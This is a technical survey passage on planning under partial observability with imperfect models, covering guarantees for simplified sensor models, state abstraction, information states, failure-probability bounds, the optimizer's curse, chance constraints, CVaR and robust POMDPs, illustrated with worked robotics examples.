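Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, bound the cost of this choice. In their method, the robot continues to update its actual belief with the original sensor model and uses the simplified one only to imagine future readings. For each state $x$ they define a discrepancy $\Delta(x)$, which is twice the total variation distance between the two models' readings in that state. For any policy, the difference between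 its values under the two models is at most

$$\sum_{i} V_i^{\max}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x_i)\right]$$

Here $i$ runs over the future steps, $V_i^{\max}$ is the most that the robot could gain or lose from step $i$ onwards, and the expectation is over the states that the policy would visit under the simplified model. This bound has the same structure as the general bound derived above, but improves on it by weighting the error in each state by how likely the robot is to go there, instead of using the worst error in any state. A simplified model can therefore be poor in a cluttered part of a building without weakening the guarantee for a route that avoids it.

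Calculating the bound takes two stages. Before the robot starts, a computer samples many states, draws readings in each from both models, and stores an estimate of $\Delta$ for each state. Only this stage of the calculation uses the model that takes more computation. While the robot plans, it looks up the stored states that an action could lead to and averages their discrepancies, weighted by the transition probabilities. The planner adds up these averages along each imagined future as it does rewards, so existing planners need little change.

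A practical planner also represents its belief with a finite set of sampled states, or particles. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2023) bounds the error this introduces, and Lev-Yehudi and colleagues extended one of its results from the optimal policy to every policy. The combined guarantee holds with high probability given enough particles, provided that rewards are bounded, the robot stays within a bounded region, and the particle filter never resamples. For a 15-step plan and a tolerance parameter of 1% of the maximum value, the formula for that probability gives a value above zero only with about 100 million particles.

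The method was tested in a simulated arena where a robot has to reach a goal without hitting a wall and gets precise readings of its position only near a row of beacons. There the original sensor model is a mixture of 1,126 Gaussian distributions, and the simplified model is a single Gaussian. Over 100 runs with each model, planning with the simplified one was much faster, even including the time to compute the bound. Maximising the guaranteed value, which is the estimate minus the bound, often led to a different choice from maximising the estimate during the first seven steps, when the robot is mostly near the beacons. The cautious version tended to steer away from them.

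This caution keeps the robot away from the beacons, where its readings are the best in the arena, because the simplified model is least exact there. The bound is also large compared with the rewards. The stored discrepancies range from about 0.07 to 0.12, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the bound allows for 100 points at each of ten remaining steps, a visit that is certain to happen to a state with a discrepancy of 0.07 adds 70 to it. The tests show that the bound is quick to compute and can change decisions, but they give no evidence that the changed decisions earn more.

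Loose bounds on the values of actions can be enough to identify the best one. Kong and Indelman (2024), in *Simplified POMDP Planning with an Alternative Observation Space and Formal Performance Guarantees*, let the planner replace sensor readings with alternatives, such as lower-resolution images, at selected points in its lookahead. The planner then computes a lower and an upper bound on each action's value under the original model. If one action's value is between 40 and 60 and no other action can be worth more than 35, the first action is optimal. If the ranges overlap, the planner tries again with more of the original readings or a different simplification. Kong and Indelman report substantial speedups in simulation with no loss of solution quality.

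In both methods, the designer can calculate the error because both the original and the simplified sensor models are available. Each guarantee only relates the simplified model to the original, so neither bound includes any error in the original model of the camera.

### Finding the size of the error

To apply any of these bounds, the designer needs a value for $e$, but the true probabilities are unknown, and estimating them from test images introduces sampling error. In the TaxiNet data from the previous section, 1,972 images belonged to class 2. Even if nothing about the camera or the airport changed, rates estimated from that many images would typically differ from the true ones by about 1.2 percentage points in total variation. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the general bound then allows a loss of about 8.8 out of a maximum of 20, and an unlucky sample would raise it further. To bring the bound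 down to 1% of the maximum value, the designer would need nearly four million images of that class. The error must also be small in every state, so the class with the fewest images limits the guarantee.

More images from the same test set would not reveal how the sensor behaves under new conditions or whether it repeats its mistakes. The general bound can cover dependent readings, but only if $e$ limits the model's error after every possible history. In the corridor where every look repeats the first, the error appears to be zero according to the confusion matrix. But after one wrong reading, the next is certain to be wrong, while the model gives this a probability of 10%, so $e$ must be 0.9 for the theorem to apply.

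## What theorems say about merging states into an abstract model

Most of the bounds so far compare two models with the same states. An abstract model has fewer states than the true system, so its designer must first decide how to average the states it merges.

### How averaging works

Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual construction. An abstraction map $\phi$ sends each detailed state $s$ to an abstract state $\bar s$. For each action $a$, a weight $\omega(s,a)$ gives every detailed state its share of the abstract state, and the shares within one abstract state add up to one. The abstract rewards and transition probabilities are then weighted averages:

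$$\bar R(\bar s,a)=\sum_{s\in\bar s}\omega(s,a)\,R(s,a),\qquad \bar T(\bar s'\mid\bar s,a)=\sum_{s\in\bar s}\omega(s,a)\sum_{s'\in\bar s'}T(s'\mid s,a)$$

Suppose a pump is either good or worn, and its control panel shows "running" in both cases. Each morning an operator decides whether to run it gently or hard. Running it gently earns 5 for the day in either condition. Running it hard earns 10 if the pump is good and loses 5 if it is worn. Overnight, a good pump becomes worn with probability 0.1 after a gentle day and 0.6 after a hard one. Maintenance restores a worn pump with probability 0.4. The operator sees the earnings too late to infer the pump's condition from them.

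If the operator nearly always runs the pump gently, it is worn on 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20% of days. A designer who takes the weights from logs of those days gives a hard day an average reward of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 7$, compared with 5 for a gentle day. The abstract model has the single state "running", so its optimal plan is to run the pump hard every day. Under that plan, however, the pump is worn on 60% of days, and a hard day earns only 1 on average. If the designer updates the weights from the new logs, the optimal plan switches back to gentle running, and the next update will switch it to hard running again. The weights change with the plan itself, not just with the route as in the icy floors example, so collecting more data under the current plan never gives the right weights for the other plan.

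Merging also destroys the Markov property, under which the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and earlier history doesn't help. The morning after a hard day, the pump is good with probability 40%. Four gentle days later the probability is 77.5%, yet the panel shows "running" both times. *Lost in abstraction*, Starre's thesis (2025), treats a problem with merged states as a special kind of POMDP. Even if the original problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), the fully observed counterpart of a POMDP, an agent that sees only $\phi(s)$ is receiving an observation of a hidden state. In Starre's example, a coffee-delivery robot knows which column of a grid it is in but not which row. If a rubbish bin blocks one row, the robot cannot tell whether moving forward will work.

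An operator who remembers past actions can do better than the abstract plan. Running the pump hard every fifth day earns $(4 \times 5 + 6.625)/5 = 5.33$ a day, where 6.625 is the average reward of a hard day when the pump is good with probability 77.5%. No other schedule earns more. The abstract model cannot represent this plan because it has only one state and so allows only one choice.

### Merging only similar states

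One remedy is to restrict which states the designer may merge. Starre and colleagues use a condition called approximate model similarity. Two states may share an abstract state only if, for every action, their rewards differ by at most $\eta$ and their probabilities of moving to any given abstract state also differ by at most $\eta$. The choice of weights then matters much less. They cite an earlier result that, for any weights, a policy that is optimal in the abstract model loses at most

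$$\frac{2\eta+2\gamma\,(|\bar S|-1)\,\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in the original MDP, where $|\bar S|$ is the number of abstract states. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and ten abstract states, an $\eta$ of 0.001 allows a loss of 7.6 out of a possible 20. With a hundred abstract states the same $\eta$ gives 76, which is no guarantee at all. The pump does not come close to meeting the condition, since a hard day's reward differs by 15 between the two merged states.

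The bound assumes the designer can calculate the averages from a known detailed model. More often, an agent has to learn the abstract model by acting and counting the outcomes. Starre and colleagues found that the standard guarantees for such counts don't always apply here, because they assume independent samples and merging states can make the samples dependent.

Their counterexample has one action and an abstract state A that covers two detailed states. From state 1 the system moves to B with probability 0.6 and otherwise to C. From state 2 these probabilities are reversed. B always leads back to state 1 and C always leads back to state 2. Starting in state 1, the first exit from A goes to B with probability 0.6 and the second does so with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. If the exits were independent, both would go to B with probability $0.6 \times 0.52 = 0.312$. The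 true probability is 0.36, because an exit to B returns the system to state 1, from which B is more likely.

They repair the guarantee with a weaker property than independence. For each sample, take the difference between what happened and what was probable from the detailed state that the agent was really in. Given everything that came before, this difference averages zero. A sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence, and Azuma's inequality limits how far its sum can drift. After $N$ samples of an action in an abstract state, the learned probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the correct averages (adding up the absolute errors) except with probability at most

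$$2^{|\bar S|}\,e^{-N\epsilon^2/8}$$

For three abstract states, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this requires about 4,060 samples, compared with about 960 under the usual formula for independent samples.

The agent accurately learns an average over the detailed states it visited. The guarantee does not cover the weights that a new policy will produce. A million days of mostly gentle running, with enough hard days mixed in, would give an excellent estimate of the 7 that misled the pump's designer. The theorem therefore also needs the similarity condition, which ensures that no set of weights gives an average that is far wrong.

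With both ingredients, Starre and colleagues extend the guarantee of R-MAX, an algorithm that explores by treating any action it has rarely tried as if it earned the maximum reward. With high probability, R-MAX comes within $3g+2\epsilon$ of the best achievable return, where

$$g = T\eta_R+\frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,\eta_T\,|\bar S|$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps that the optimal policy needs to come close to its long-run value, and $\eta_R$ and $\eta_T$ are the permitted differences in rewards and transitions. With 20 steps, ten abstract states and differences of 0.001, the penalty $3g$ is 5.8, while the agent can earn at most 20 over those steps. In exchange, the learning time grows with the number of abstract states instead of the number of detailed ones. The proof also assumes that the agent can always get back to every state, so it does not cover a robot that can destroy itself while exploring.

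Faster learning and planning can be worth some loss of accuracy. Starre also tested abstraction in problems that were already partially observable before abstraction, with limited time for each decision. Smaller models let the planner run more simulations, which sometimes improved performance even when the abstraction had removed information that an optimal policy needs. Abstract models also helped when the number of simulations was fixed, because they pool experience that is kept separate in the full model. That advantage shrinks as data accumulate, and the full model may eventually perform better.

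### Keeping enough of the history

The pump's operator needed to remember only how many gentle days had passed since the last hard one. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gives general conditions under which such a summary is good enough for planning. It defines an information state as a summary of past actions and observations that predicts both the expected reward of each action and the summary's own next value as accurately as the full history does. A planner that uses an information state can perform as well as one that uses the full history.

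The belief in a POMDP is an information state, but much smaller ones can exist. An information state need not identify the hidden state or predict every observation. For example, if a robot's camera shows a television, the information state can leave out the picture on the screen as long as the picture affects neither the rewards nor the rest of the information state. For the pump, the number of gentle days since the last hard one meets both requirements exactly.

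An approximate information state may miss each requirement by a limited amount. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the predicted reward and $\delta$ the largest total variation error in the predicted next summary. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the task lasts $T$ steps, the theorem of Subramanian and colleagues implies a loss of at most

$$2T\varepsilon+T(T-1)\,\delta$$

Each step adds a reward error of up to $\varepsilon$, plus up to $\delta$ times the remaining reward, which is at most the number of steps left. As in the general bound for a wrong model, the loss is at most twice the sum of these errors, and the part of the bound due to mispredicted transitions grows with the square of the horizon. For 20 steps with both errors at 0.01, the loss is at most 4.2 out of 20. The theorem also allows other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, which give a smaller bound when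 similar summaries have similar values.

The pump example shows how much the loss depends on the choice of summary. Suppose the operator stops counting at four, so the summary is 0, 1, 2, 3 or "4 or more". Within the last group, the expected reward of a hard day ranges from 6.63 to 7. A prediction of 6.81 is never off by more than 0.19, and the next summary is always predictable, so the theorem limits the loss to 0.38 a day. The actual long-run loss is zero, because the best schedule for the capped counter is still one hard day in five. With no counter, the prediction of 7 is off by 6 on the morning after a hard day, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 12 a day. The actual loss is 4.3 a day.

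Both errors are worst cases over every possible history, which makes the theorem hard to apply to a learned summary. Subramanian and colleagues train a summary from data by reducing a weighted sum of the two squared errors, and report experiments on problems from small textbook examples to large grid worlds. But training can only reduce the errors on histories that occur in the data. If the pump's logs contain one hard day a month, a predictor with no memory forecasts 7 for a hard day and is almost exactly right every time. A designer who put that training error into the theorem would conclude that the plan loses almost nothing. But the plan would run the pump hard every day, which produces histories that are not in the logs, and there the forecast is off by 6.

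A low training loss therefore supports the guarantee only for histories like those in the data, and a newly optimised policy tends to produce different ones. Collecting data under the new policy would reveal the pump's problem within days, but it would not give a bound for the next policy.

### Acting on a best guess of the abstract state

Many robots keep neither a belief nor a learned summary. They estimate the current abstract state and look up the action for it in a policy computed by solving the abstract model as a fully observed MDP. This certainty-equivalent policy is optimal for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs if the estimate is the mean of the belief, but not in general. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss from using such a policy.

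The bound depends on an estimation error $\eta_t$ (different from the $\eta$ above). This is the largest expected distance between the true abstract state and the estimate, given any history up to time $t$. The estimator can be any function of the history, including the latest sensor reading or a filter with the wrong error rates, because the theorem measures its error against the true system.

The theorem also requires smoothness. If two detailed states map to abstract states a distance $x$ apart, their costs under the same action must differ by at most $F^c(x)$, and their distributions over the next abstract state by at most $F^P(x)$ in Wasserstein distance. Both functions must be concave and nondecreasing. Their values at $x=0$ limit the differences between states that the abstraction merges, so they serve as the similarity condition.

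Bozkurt and colleagues prove the result by showing that the estimate is itself an approximate information state. Its reward error is at most $F^c(\eta_t)$. Its error in predicting its own next value is at most $F^P(\eta_t)+\eta_{t+1}$, because the system may start from a different state than the estimate suggests and the next estimate may be wrong as well. Over $T$ steps the loss is at most

$$2\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}F^c(\eta_t)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl(F^P(\eta_t)+\eta_{t+1}\bigr)L_{t+1}\right]$$

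where $L_{t+1}$ is the steepest rate at which the abstract model's remaining cost changes with the abstract state.

One of their examples combines sensor noise with rounding. If a reading is always within $r$ of the true position and every point in a grid cell is within $R$ of the cell's representative point, the estimation error is at most $r+2R$. Their example has no numbers, so suppose a cart runs on a five-metre track divided into 20-centimetre cells. Its sensor is accurate to 10 centimetres, so $r=R=0.1$ and the estimation error is at most 0.3 metres. At each of ten steps, the cart receives a penalty equal to its distance in metres from a mark at the centre of the track, and it can then move any whole number of cells without error.

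Two positions in the same cell can differ in cost by up to 0.2, so $F^c(x)=x+0.2$. Equal moves keep the distance between cells the same, so $F^P(x)=x$. The remaining cost changes by 1 per metre, because one move is enough to reach the mark from anywhere. The bound is therefore $2\,[10\times0.5+9\times0.6]=20.8$, which rules out little because no policy can cost more than 25 on this track. A direct argument gives a much smaller bound of 1.8, because the reading and the rounding are each off by at most 10 centimetres, which keeps the cart within 20 centimetres of the mark after every move.

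If the sensor were perfect, only the merging would matter, and a corollary for that case reduces the bound to 4. The paper describes the corollary as a finite-horizon version of a result for DeepMDP, a method that learns a continuous abstract (latent) state space. For learned abstractions, the smoothness condition is again the obstacle, because it must hold for every pair of detailed states, not only for pairs in the training data.

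Certainty equivalence best suits systems whose estimation error is small after every history. Some designs can keep the error small. In another of the paper's examples, a sensor beside a machine tracks the remote controller's estimate and transmits the true state whenever the estimate is off by more than a set threshold. In the corridor from the first section, the error is large before the first look, because any guess about the obstacle is wrong half the time. The reward for entering differs by 110 between a clear and a blocked corridor. If the two states count as one unit apart, the bound is at least $2\times0.5\times110=110$, which is the whole difference between the best and the worst outcome.

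Bozkurt and colleagues also warn that a certainty-equivalent policy never gives up reward to gain information. The policy comes from a model in which the state is already known, so an action that only reveals the state lowers the reward and brings no benefit. If the corridor robot chose its own actions with such a policy, it would never look. It would leave or enter on its initial guess and earn 0 at best, compared with 2.25 for the plan that looks. Looking doesn't tighten the bound either, because the bound's estimation error covers all histories, including those in which the robot never looked.

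### Treating the hidden detail as an adversary

A designer who does not trust any set of weights can use a method that needs none. *Motion Planning under Partial Observability using Game-Based Abstraction* (Winterer, Junges and colleagues) merges all states that produce the same observation and turns the planning problem into a game. The robot chooses an action knowing only the abstract state. An adversary then chooses which of the merged states the system is in, and that state's transition probabilities determine what happens next. An existing program for such games finds the robot's best policy against the adversary's worst choices.

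If the policy reaches its goal without a collision with probability at least $p$ in the game, it does so with probability at least $p$ in the original POMDP, because the adversary can imitate anything the hidden state might do. For the pump, the adversary would make every hard day a worn day, so the plan would be to run gently, which guarantees 5 a day. That is 0.33 less than the best schedule earns but 4 more than the plan based on averages earns.

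Winterer and colleagues tested the method on a robot that crosses a room while a vacuum cleaner moves at random. The robot sees the cleaner only within three cells and never behind an obstacle, so the abstraction merges all of the cleaner's unseen positions. In a room of 5 by 5 cells, the policy obtained from the game was guaranteed to cross safely with probability at least 97.4%. The best policy for the exact POMDP achieves 98.8%, but computing it took nearly three minutes, while solving the game took less than a second. At 6 by 6 the exact method ran out of memory, while the game could still be solved for rooms of 50 by 50.

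Caution lowered the guarantee much more in narrow corridors. In a corridor four cells wide, the guarantee was 92.3% at a length of 40 cells and 83.4% at a length of 100. The adversary can move the unseen cleaner to any hidden position, so a robot that has passed the cleaner may meet it again further on. Winterer and colleagues then added a record of the regions that the cleaner could have reached since the robot last saw it. This raised the guarantee to 98.0% at every length they tried.

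A low guarantee does not prove that the policy is dangerous, because the policy's real safety may be higher and the software could not yet compute it. A low guarantee can still show where better sensing would help. For two rooms joined by a doorway that the robot could not see through, the guarantee was 51%, and adding two cameras raised it to 99.8%.

Remembering more of the history helps in these games by ruling out positions that the cleaner cannot have reached, but it does not rule out positions that are possible but unlikely. The pump may be worn after any number of gentle days, so a planner with a day counter would still never run it hard. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) offers a related method for designers who have no probabilities, and proves that a planner can use an approximate summary of the history with a bounded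 loss in worst-case performance. The authors call their learning example a toy problem and leave realistic tests to future work.

The adversary in the vacuum-cleaner game controls only what the robot cannot see. Winterer and colleagues assume that the robot always knows its own position, sees the cleaner whenever the cleaner is in view, and knows the probabilities of the cleaner's movements. If an image classifier sometimes misses a cleaner that is in view, the robot may face a situation that the game does not include, and the guarantee no longer applies.

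## Why a small loss of reward can hide a large rise in risk

A policy can earn nearly optimal reward on the true system and still be unsafe. Suppose a crash subtracts 100 points from a robot's reward, and a theorem guarantees that its policy's expected reward is within 1 point of the best possible. The policy's crash probability could then be one percentage point higher than the best policy's, because 1% of 100 is 1. If the safety requirement is at most one crash in 1,000 runs, that increase alone is ten times the limit. The increase can be even larger if the riskier policy gains reward elsewhere. For example, a shortcut that gains 3 points by reducing travel time but adds four percentage points of crash risk lowers expected reward by only 1 point.

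An optimal policy can be unsafe even when its model is exactly right. In the corridor from the first section, the optimal plan enters when "clear" readings lead by two. It earns a reward of 2.25 and crashes in 0.55% of corridors. A plan that waits for a lead of three earns 2.16 and crashes in 0.06%. Giving up 0.09 points of reward therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about nine, and only the second plan meets a 0.1% crash requirement.

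The general value-difference bound and the results of Demirci and colleagues limit expected reward or cost, so they do not rule out a large rise in risk when the loss of reward is small. A safety requirement needs a bound on the failure probability itself.

### A bound on the failure probability

The argument behind the value-difference bound also works for failures. With $e$ again the largest model error per step, a fixed policy's runs in the planning model and in the true system separate within $T$ steps with probability at most $1-(1-e)^T$. Until they separate, either both have failed or neither has, so the failure probabilities satisfy

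$$\left|P_{\text{true}}(\text{fail})-P_{\text{model}}(\text{fail})\right| \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^T \;\le\; Te$$

For 100 steps and an error of 0.001 per step, the middle expression is 9.5% and the simpler one is 10%. A policy that fails in 0.05% of runs in the model may therefore fail in nearly 10% of runs on the true system. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.1% over 100 steps, the designer needs an error of at most 0.00001 per step, even if the policy never fails in the model. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is that low, the designer would need about 300,000 error-free trials for every state.

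*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for Markov chains, which are systems with no choices left to make, such as a robot running a fixed policy. It credits the formula to Bian and Abate and gives an example that reaches the bound exactly. The earlier machine that never breaks in the model also reaches it. If the machine really breaks with probability 0.001 at every step, its failure probability after 100 steps is 9.5%, the same as the bound. Any general bound must therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps while $Te$ is small.

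Many systems do better than this worst case. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) notes that such bounds quickly approach 1 over long periods, while the actual differences are usually much smaller. If most runs end early, errors have less time to accumulate. For this case, Spork and colleagues replace $T$ in the bound with the expected number of steps until the run either fails or can no longer fail. For a delivery robot that finishes in 12 steps on average, an error of 0.001 per step changes the crash probability by at most 1.2 percentage points, even though some runs take much longer. The bound holds only if the model correctly identifies which states can still lead to failure.

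### From "never fails" to "fails eventually"

Suppose a robot passes a hazard at every step and crashes only if its classifier misses the hazard. If the miss rate is 0.001 and misses are independent, the probability of a crash within 1,000 steps is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. Within 5,000 steps it is 99.3%. Over an unlimited run, the probability of a crash jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the miss rate is above zero.

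Such a jump can make it dangerous to merge states that look identical in the model. Programs that verify probabilistic models often save computation by merging states with identical behaviour, called bisimilar states. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, describe two states that the system never leaves when a certain probability is zero. At any positive value, the system eventually leaves one of them for a state with a different label but stays in the other for ever, so the standard measure of behavioural distance between them jumps from 0 to 1. They warn that merging such states may be unsafe if the probabilities are only estimates.

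Other bisimilar states stay similar under small errors. If one person tosses a fair coin until it lands on tails and another does the same with a coin whose chance of tails is off by 0.001, the behavioural distance is only about 0.2%. Both soon finish in the same state, so the bias has little time to matter. Fatmi and colleagues used this idea to build a test, which two states pass if their random moves can be paired so that the two runs are certain to meet in the same state. A sequel, *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026), proves that the distance between bisimilar states stays small under all sufficiently small errors if and only if they pass this test. It also gives an algorithm that checks whether the distance between any two states can jump under small errors. In the paper's experiments, this check added little to the computation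 needed for the distance itself.

Limiting the number of steps removes the jump. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) compares an unbreakable ideal padlock with a real one and proves that the real one can be treated as unbreakable for the first 1,000 steps with an error of about 1%. The permitted error grows linearly with the number of steps. Test data can support a similar claim about a robot, but no finite number of error-free tests can show that it will never fail.

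### Why optimisation makes matters worse

The bound $Te$ holds for every policy as long as $e$ limits the error in every state. Designers more often know only the average error over their test data, and the planner may then choose a policy for which the error is unusually large. The planner compares many policies and picks the one with the highest estimated value. A policy can rank first because it is good or because the model overstates its value, so the chosen policy's estimate is too high on average even if no single estimate is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, which is closely related to overfitting in machine learning.

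Suppose all the alternatives are equally good, and their estimation errors are independent and normally distributed with variance one. On average, the alternative with the highest estimate looks 0.85 better than it is when there are three alternatives, and 1.54 better when there are ten. For a thousand, the figure would be about 3.2. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that this average overestimate is never negative. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best alternative, while its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as that of the truly best alternative, which is zero on average.

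The curse is weaker when some policies are clearly better than others. For three alternatives with true values one standard deviation apart, the winner is overestimated by 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper reported 0.22, but in their correction Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to an error in their simulation. Errors that raise all estimates together also matter less. Policies computed from the same planning model share many of their errors, but if the model understates the danger of one doorway, it favours routes through that doorway.

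The same selection also biases estimates of risk. Suppose ten policies each fail in 1% of runs, and the designer simulates each one 1,000 times and picks the one with the fewest failures. That policy will have about 5.5 failures on average instead of 10, so its risk will appear to be 0.55%. Simulating the chosen policy another 1,000 times would correct this error, but not an error in the simulator, which would affect the new runs in the same way.

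A planner that looks ahead makes this kind of selection many times. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, connects the effect to decision trees that alternate between maximising and averaging. A POMDP planner searches a tree of this form, taking the best action at each belief and averaging over the readings that could follow. Averaging cancels independent errors but not the bias from maximising, which is upwards on every branch.

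Evaluating the chosen policy with a fitted model has a similar weakness. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*, and all but two used this kind of evaluation. The paper shows that this method can report large benefits that do not exist, even when all the usual justifications for it hold.

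Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior distribution over the true values. If the true values vary around a known average as much as the errors do, a policy that looks 2 points better than average is probably only about 1 point better. This removes the bias when the prior is right, but Ben-Haim points out that the designer needs a source for the necessary distributions.

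### Putting safety in a constraint

Even with accurate risk estimates, a planner that maximises reward will accept more risk whenever the reward is high enough. A larger crash penalty can prevent this, but the designer has to find the right size. In the corridor, waiting for a lead of three is better than waiting for a lead of two only if the penalty exceeds about 118. If each look deducted 2 points instead of 1, the penalty would have to exceed about 235.

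A chance-constrained POMDP lets the designer limit the probability of failure directly. In the definition used in *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024), the designer lists the state-action pairs that count as failures and sets a limit $\Delta$. The planner then maximises expected reward among the policies whose probability of ever failing is at most $\Delta$. With a limit of 0.1%, the planner must reject the plan that enters at a lead of two, and the reward lost by looking no longer affects how much risk is acceptable.

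The planner still calculates the failure probability from its own model. If the corridor detector is right only 75% of the time, the plan that waits for a lead of three crashes in 1.25% of corridors, although the calculated figure is 0.06%. If every look repeats the first, the plan crashes in 5% of corridors. The constraint appears to be satisfied in both cases.

Moss and colleagues' algorithm, ConstrainedZero, adds its own approximations. A neural network trained on simulated runs estimates the probability $p'$ of a later failure from the current belief. The search combines this estimate with the immediate risk $p$ as $p+(1-p)p'$, which treats the two failures as independent. When the risks are small, this assumption can understate the total only slightly. For example, two risks of 1% give 1.99%, and the true total cannot be more than 2%.

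The search can also discount later failures, and this may matter more. With a discount factor of 0.95, a risk of 0.1% per step adds up to at most 2%, although the true risk over 1,000 steps is 63%. ConstrainedZero limits this distortion to the steps inside its search tree, because its network learns from undiscounted outcomes. Moss and colleagues report that the method can achieve a target level of safety in three simulated problems, including aircraft collision avoidance. But the planner and its training runs use the same model, so the results are weak evidence of how the method performs when that model is wrong.

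### Measuring the worst outcomes

A chance constraint treats a scratched bumper and a fatal collision alike if both count as failures. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also takes severity into account. At level $\alpha$, it is the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. If only crashes count as losses in the corridor, the worst 1% of runs lose an average of 55 points under the plan that enters at a lead of two, and 6 points under the plan that waits for three. A planner that only minimised CVaR would instead leave every corridor immediately, because that reduces the loss to zero.

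The CVaR value depends on which costs it is calculated from. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) adds up the expected cost at each belief and applies CVaR to that total. In the corridor, entering at a belief of 98.8% would then always count as a gain of 8.66, an average over many successes and a few crashes, so the crashes would never appear among the worst outcomes. To include them, the designer has to apply CVaR to the costs that actually occur.

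CVaR gives some protection against a wrong model when it includes the crashes. It equals the highest expected cost under any distribution that makes each outcome at most $1/\alpha$ times as likely as the model does. For the worst 1% of runs, this allows crashes to be up to 100 times as likely as the model predicts. For the plan that waits for a lead of three, repeated looks make crashes 82 times as likely. This raises the expected crash cost to 5 points, which is still below the 6 that CVaR allowed for.

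However, CVaR is more sensitive to model error than an average is. If costs lie between 0 and 100 and the two distributions of whole runs differ by $d$ in total variation, the expected costs differ by at most $100d$, but the CVaRs for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs can differ by up to $100d/\alpha$. To keep the error in CVaR below 10 points for the worst 1% of runs, $d$ has to be below 0.1%. Over 100 steps, the bound $Te$ guarantees this only if the error per step, $e$, is below 0.00001.

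Pariente and Indelman derive related bounds for planners that use a simplified transition or observation model to save time. In their simulations, the bounds reliably separated safe policies from dangerous ones. As in the earlier work on simplified sensor models, the guarantees relate the simplified model to an original model that the designer has to trust.

Neither approach can correct a probability that the model wrongly sets to zero. If the model gives a crash zero probability, multiplying that probability by 100 still gives zero, so the policy meets every chance constraint on crashes and its CVaR includes no crash cost. Robust policies can avoid this by allowing for a range of error rates instead of a single estimate.

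## Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust planner considers a set of models and judges each policy by the model that is worst for it. Suppose tests show only that the corridor detector's accuracy is between 75% and 90%. The plan that enters when "clear" readings lead by two is worth 2.25 at 90% accuracy and −2.23 at 75%, so it guarantees only −2.23. Leaving at once is worth 0 at any accuracy, and no policy can guarantee more because none is worth more than 0 with a 75% detector. A robust planner therefore leaves, which forgoes 2.25 per corridor if the detector is 90% accurate.

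A robust POMDP has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary POMDP, but it replaces the single transition and observation model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ of models. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case value:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{(T,O)\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb E^{\pi}_{T,O}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

If the true system is in the set of models, the policy earns at least its worst-case value on average. Researchers often describe the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary, usually called nature, chooses the probabilities.

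### From one belief to a set of beliefs

The filter produces one belief for each possible accuracy of the detector, so when the accuracy is only known to lie in a range, it produces a set of beliefs. After two "clear" readings, the probability that the corridor is clear is 90% if the detector is 75% accurate and 98.8% if it is 90% accurate. Without probabilities for the accuracies themselves, the robot has no basis for choosing between these numbers or averaging them, so it has to keep the whole set of beliefs from 90% to 98.8%.

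The width of the set depends on how freely the errors can vary. If the robot gets one "clear" and one "blocked" reading and the detector's accuracy is a single fixed number, the readings cancel and the belief that the corridor is clear is 50%. If the detector may be 90% accurate in clear corridors and 75% accurate in blocked ones, or the reverse, the belief can be anywhere from 32% to 68%. If the accuracy can also change between looks, one reading may count three times as much as the other, and the range is 25% to 75%. After two readings of each kind, that range is 10% to 90%, so more evidence can widen the set.

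Most algorithms require a rectangular uncertainty set, in which the adversary chooses the probabilities for each state and action independently. In fully observed problems, the planner can then find the worst model by solving a small separate problem for each state and action, working backwards from later steps to earlier ones as usual. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) present these methods. Without rectangularity, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

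Rectangularity can make the planner too cautious, because it lets the adversary combine errors that never occur together. For example, lowering the threshold at which a detector reports "blocked" makes it more accurate in blocked corridors and less accurate in clear ones. A rectangular set still allows both accuracies to be at their lowest at the same time.

Many solvers accept uncertainty only in the transitions. This restriction loses no generality, because *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to move uncertainty about readings into the transitions by making the latest reading part of the state. The corridor then has states such as "clear, but the last reading was 'blocked'", and a detector error becomes a transition to a state with the wrong reading. If the designer then assumes rectangularity over these larger states, the adversary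 can also make the detector's accuracy depend on the previous reading.

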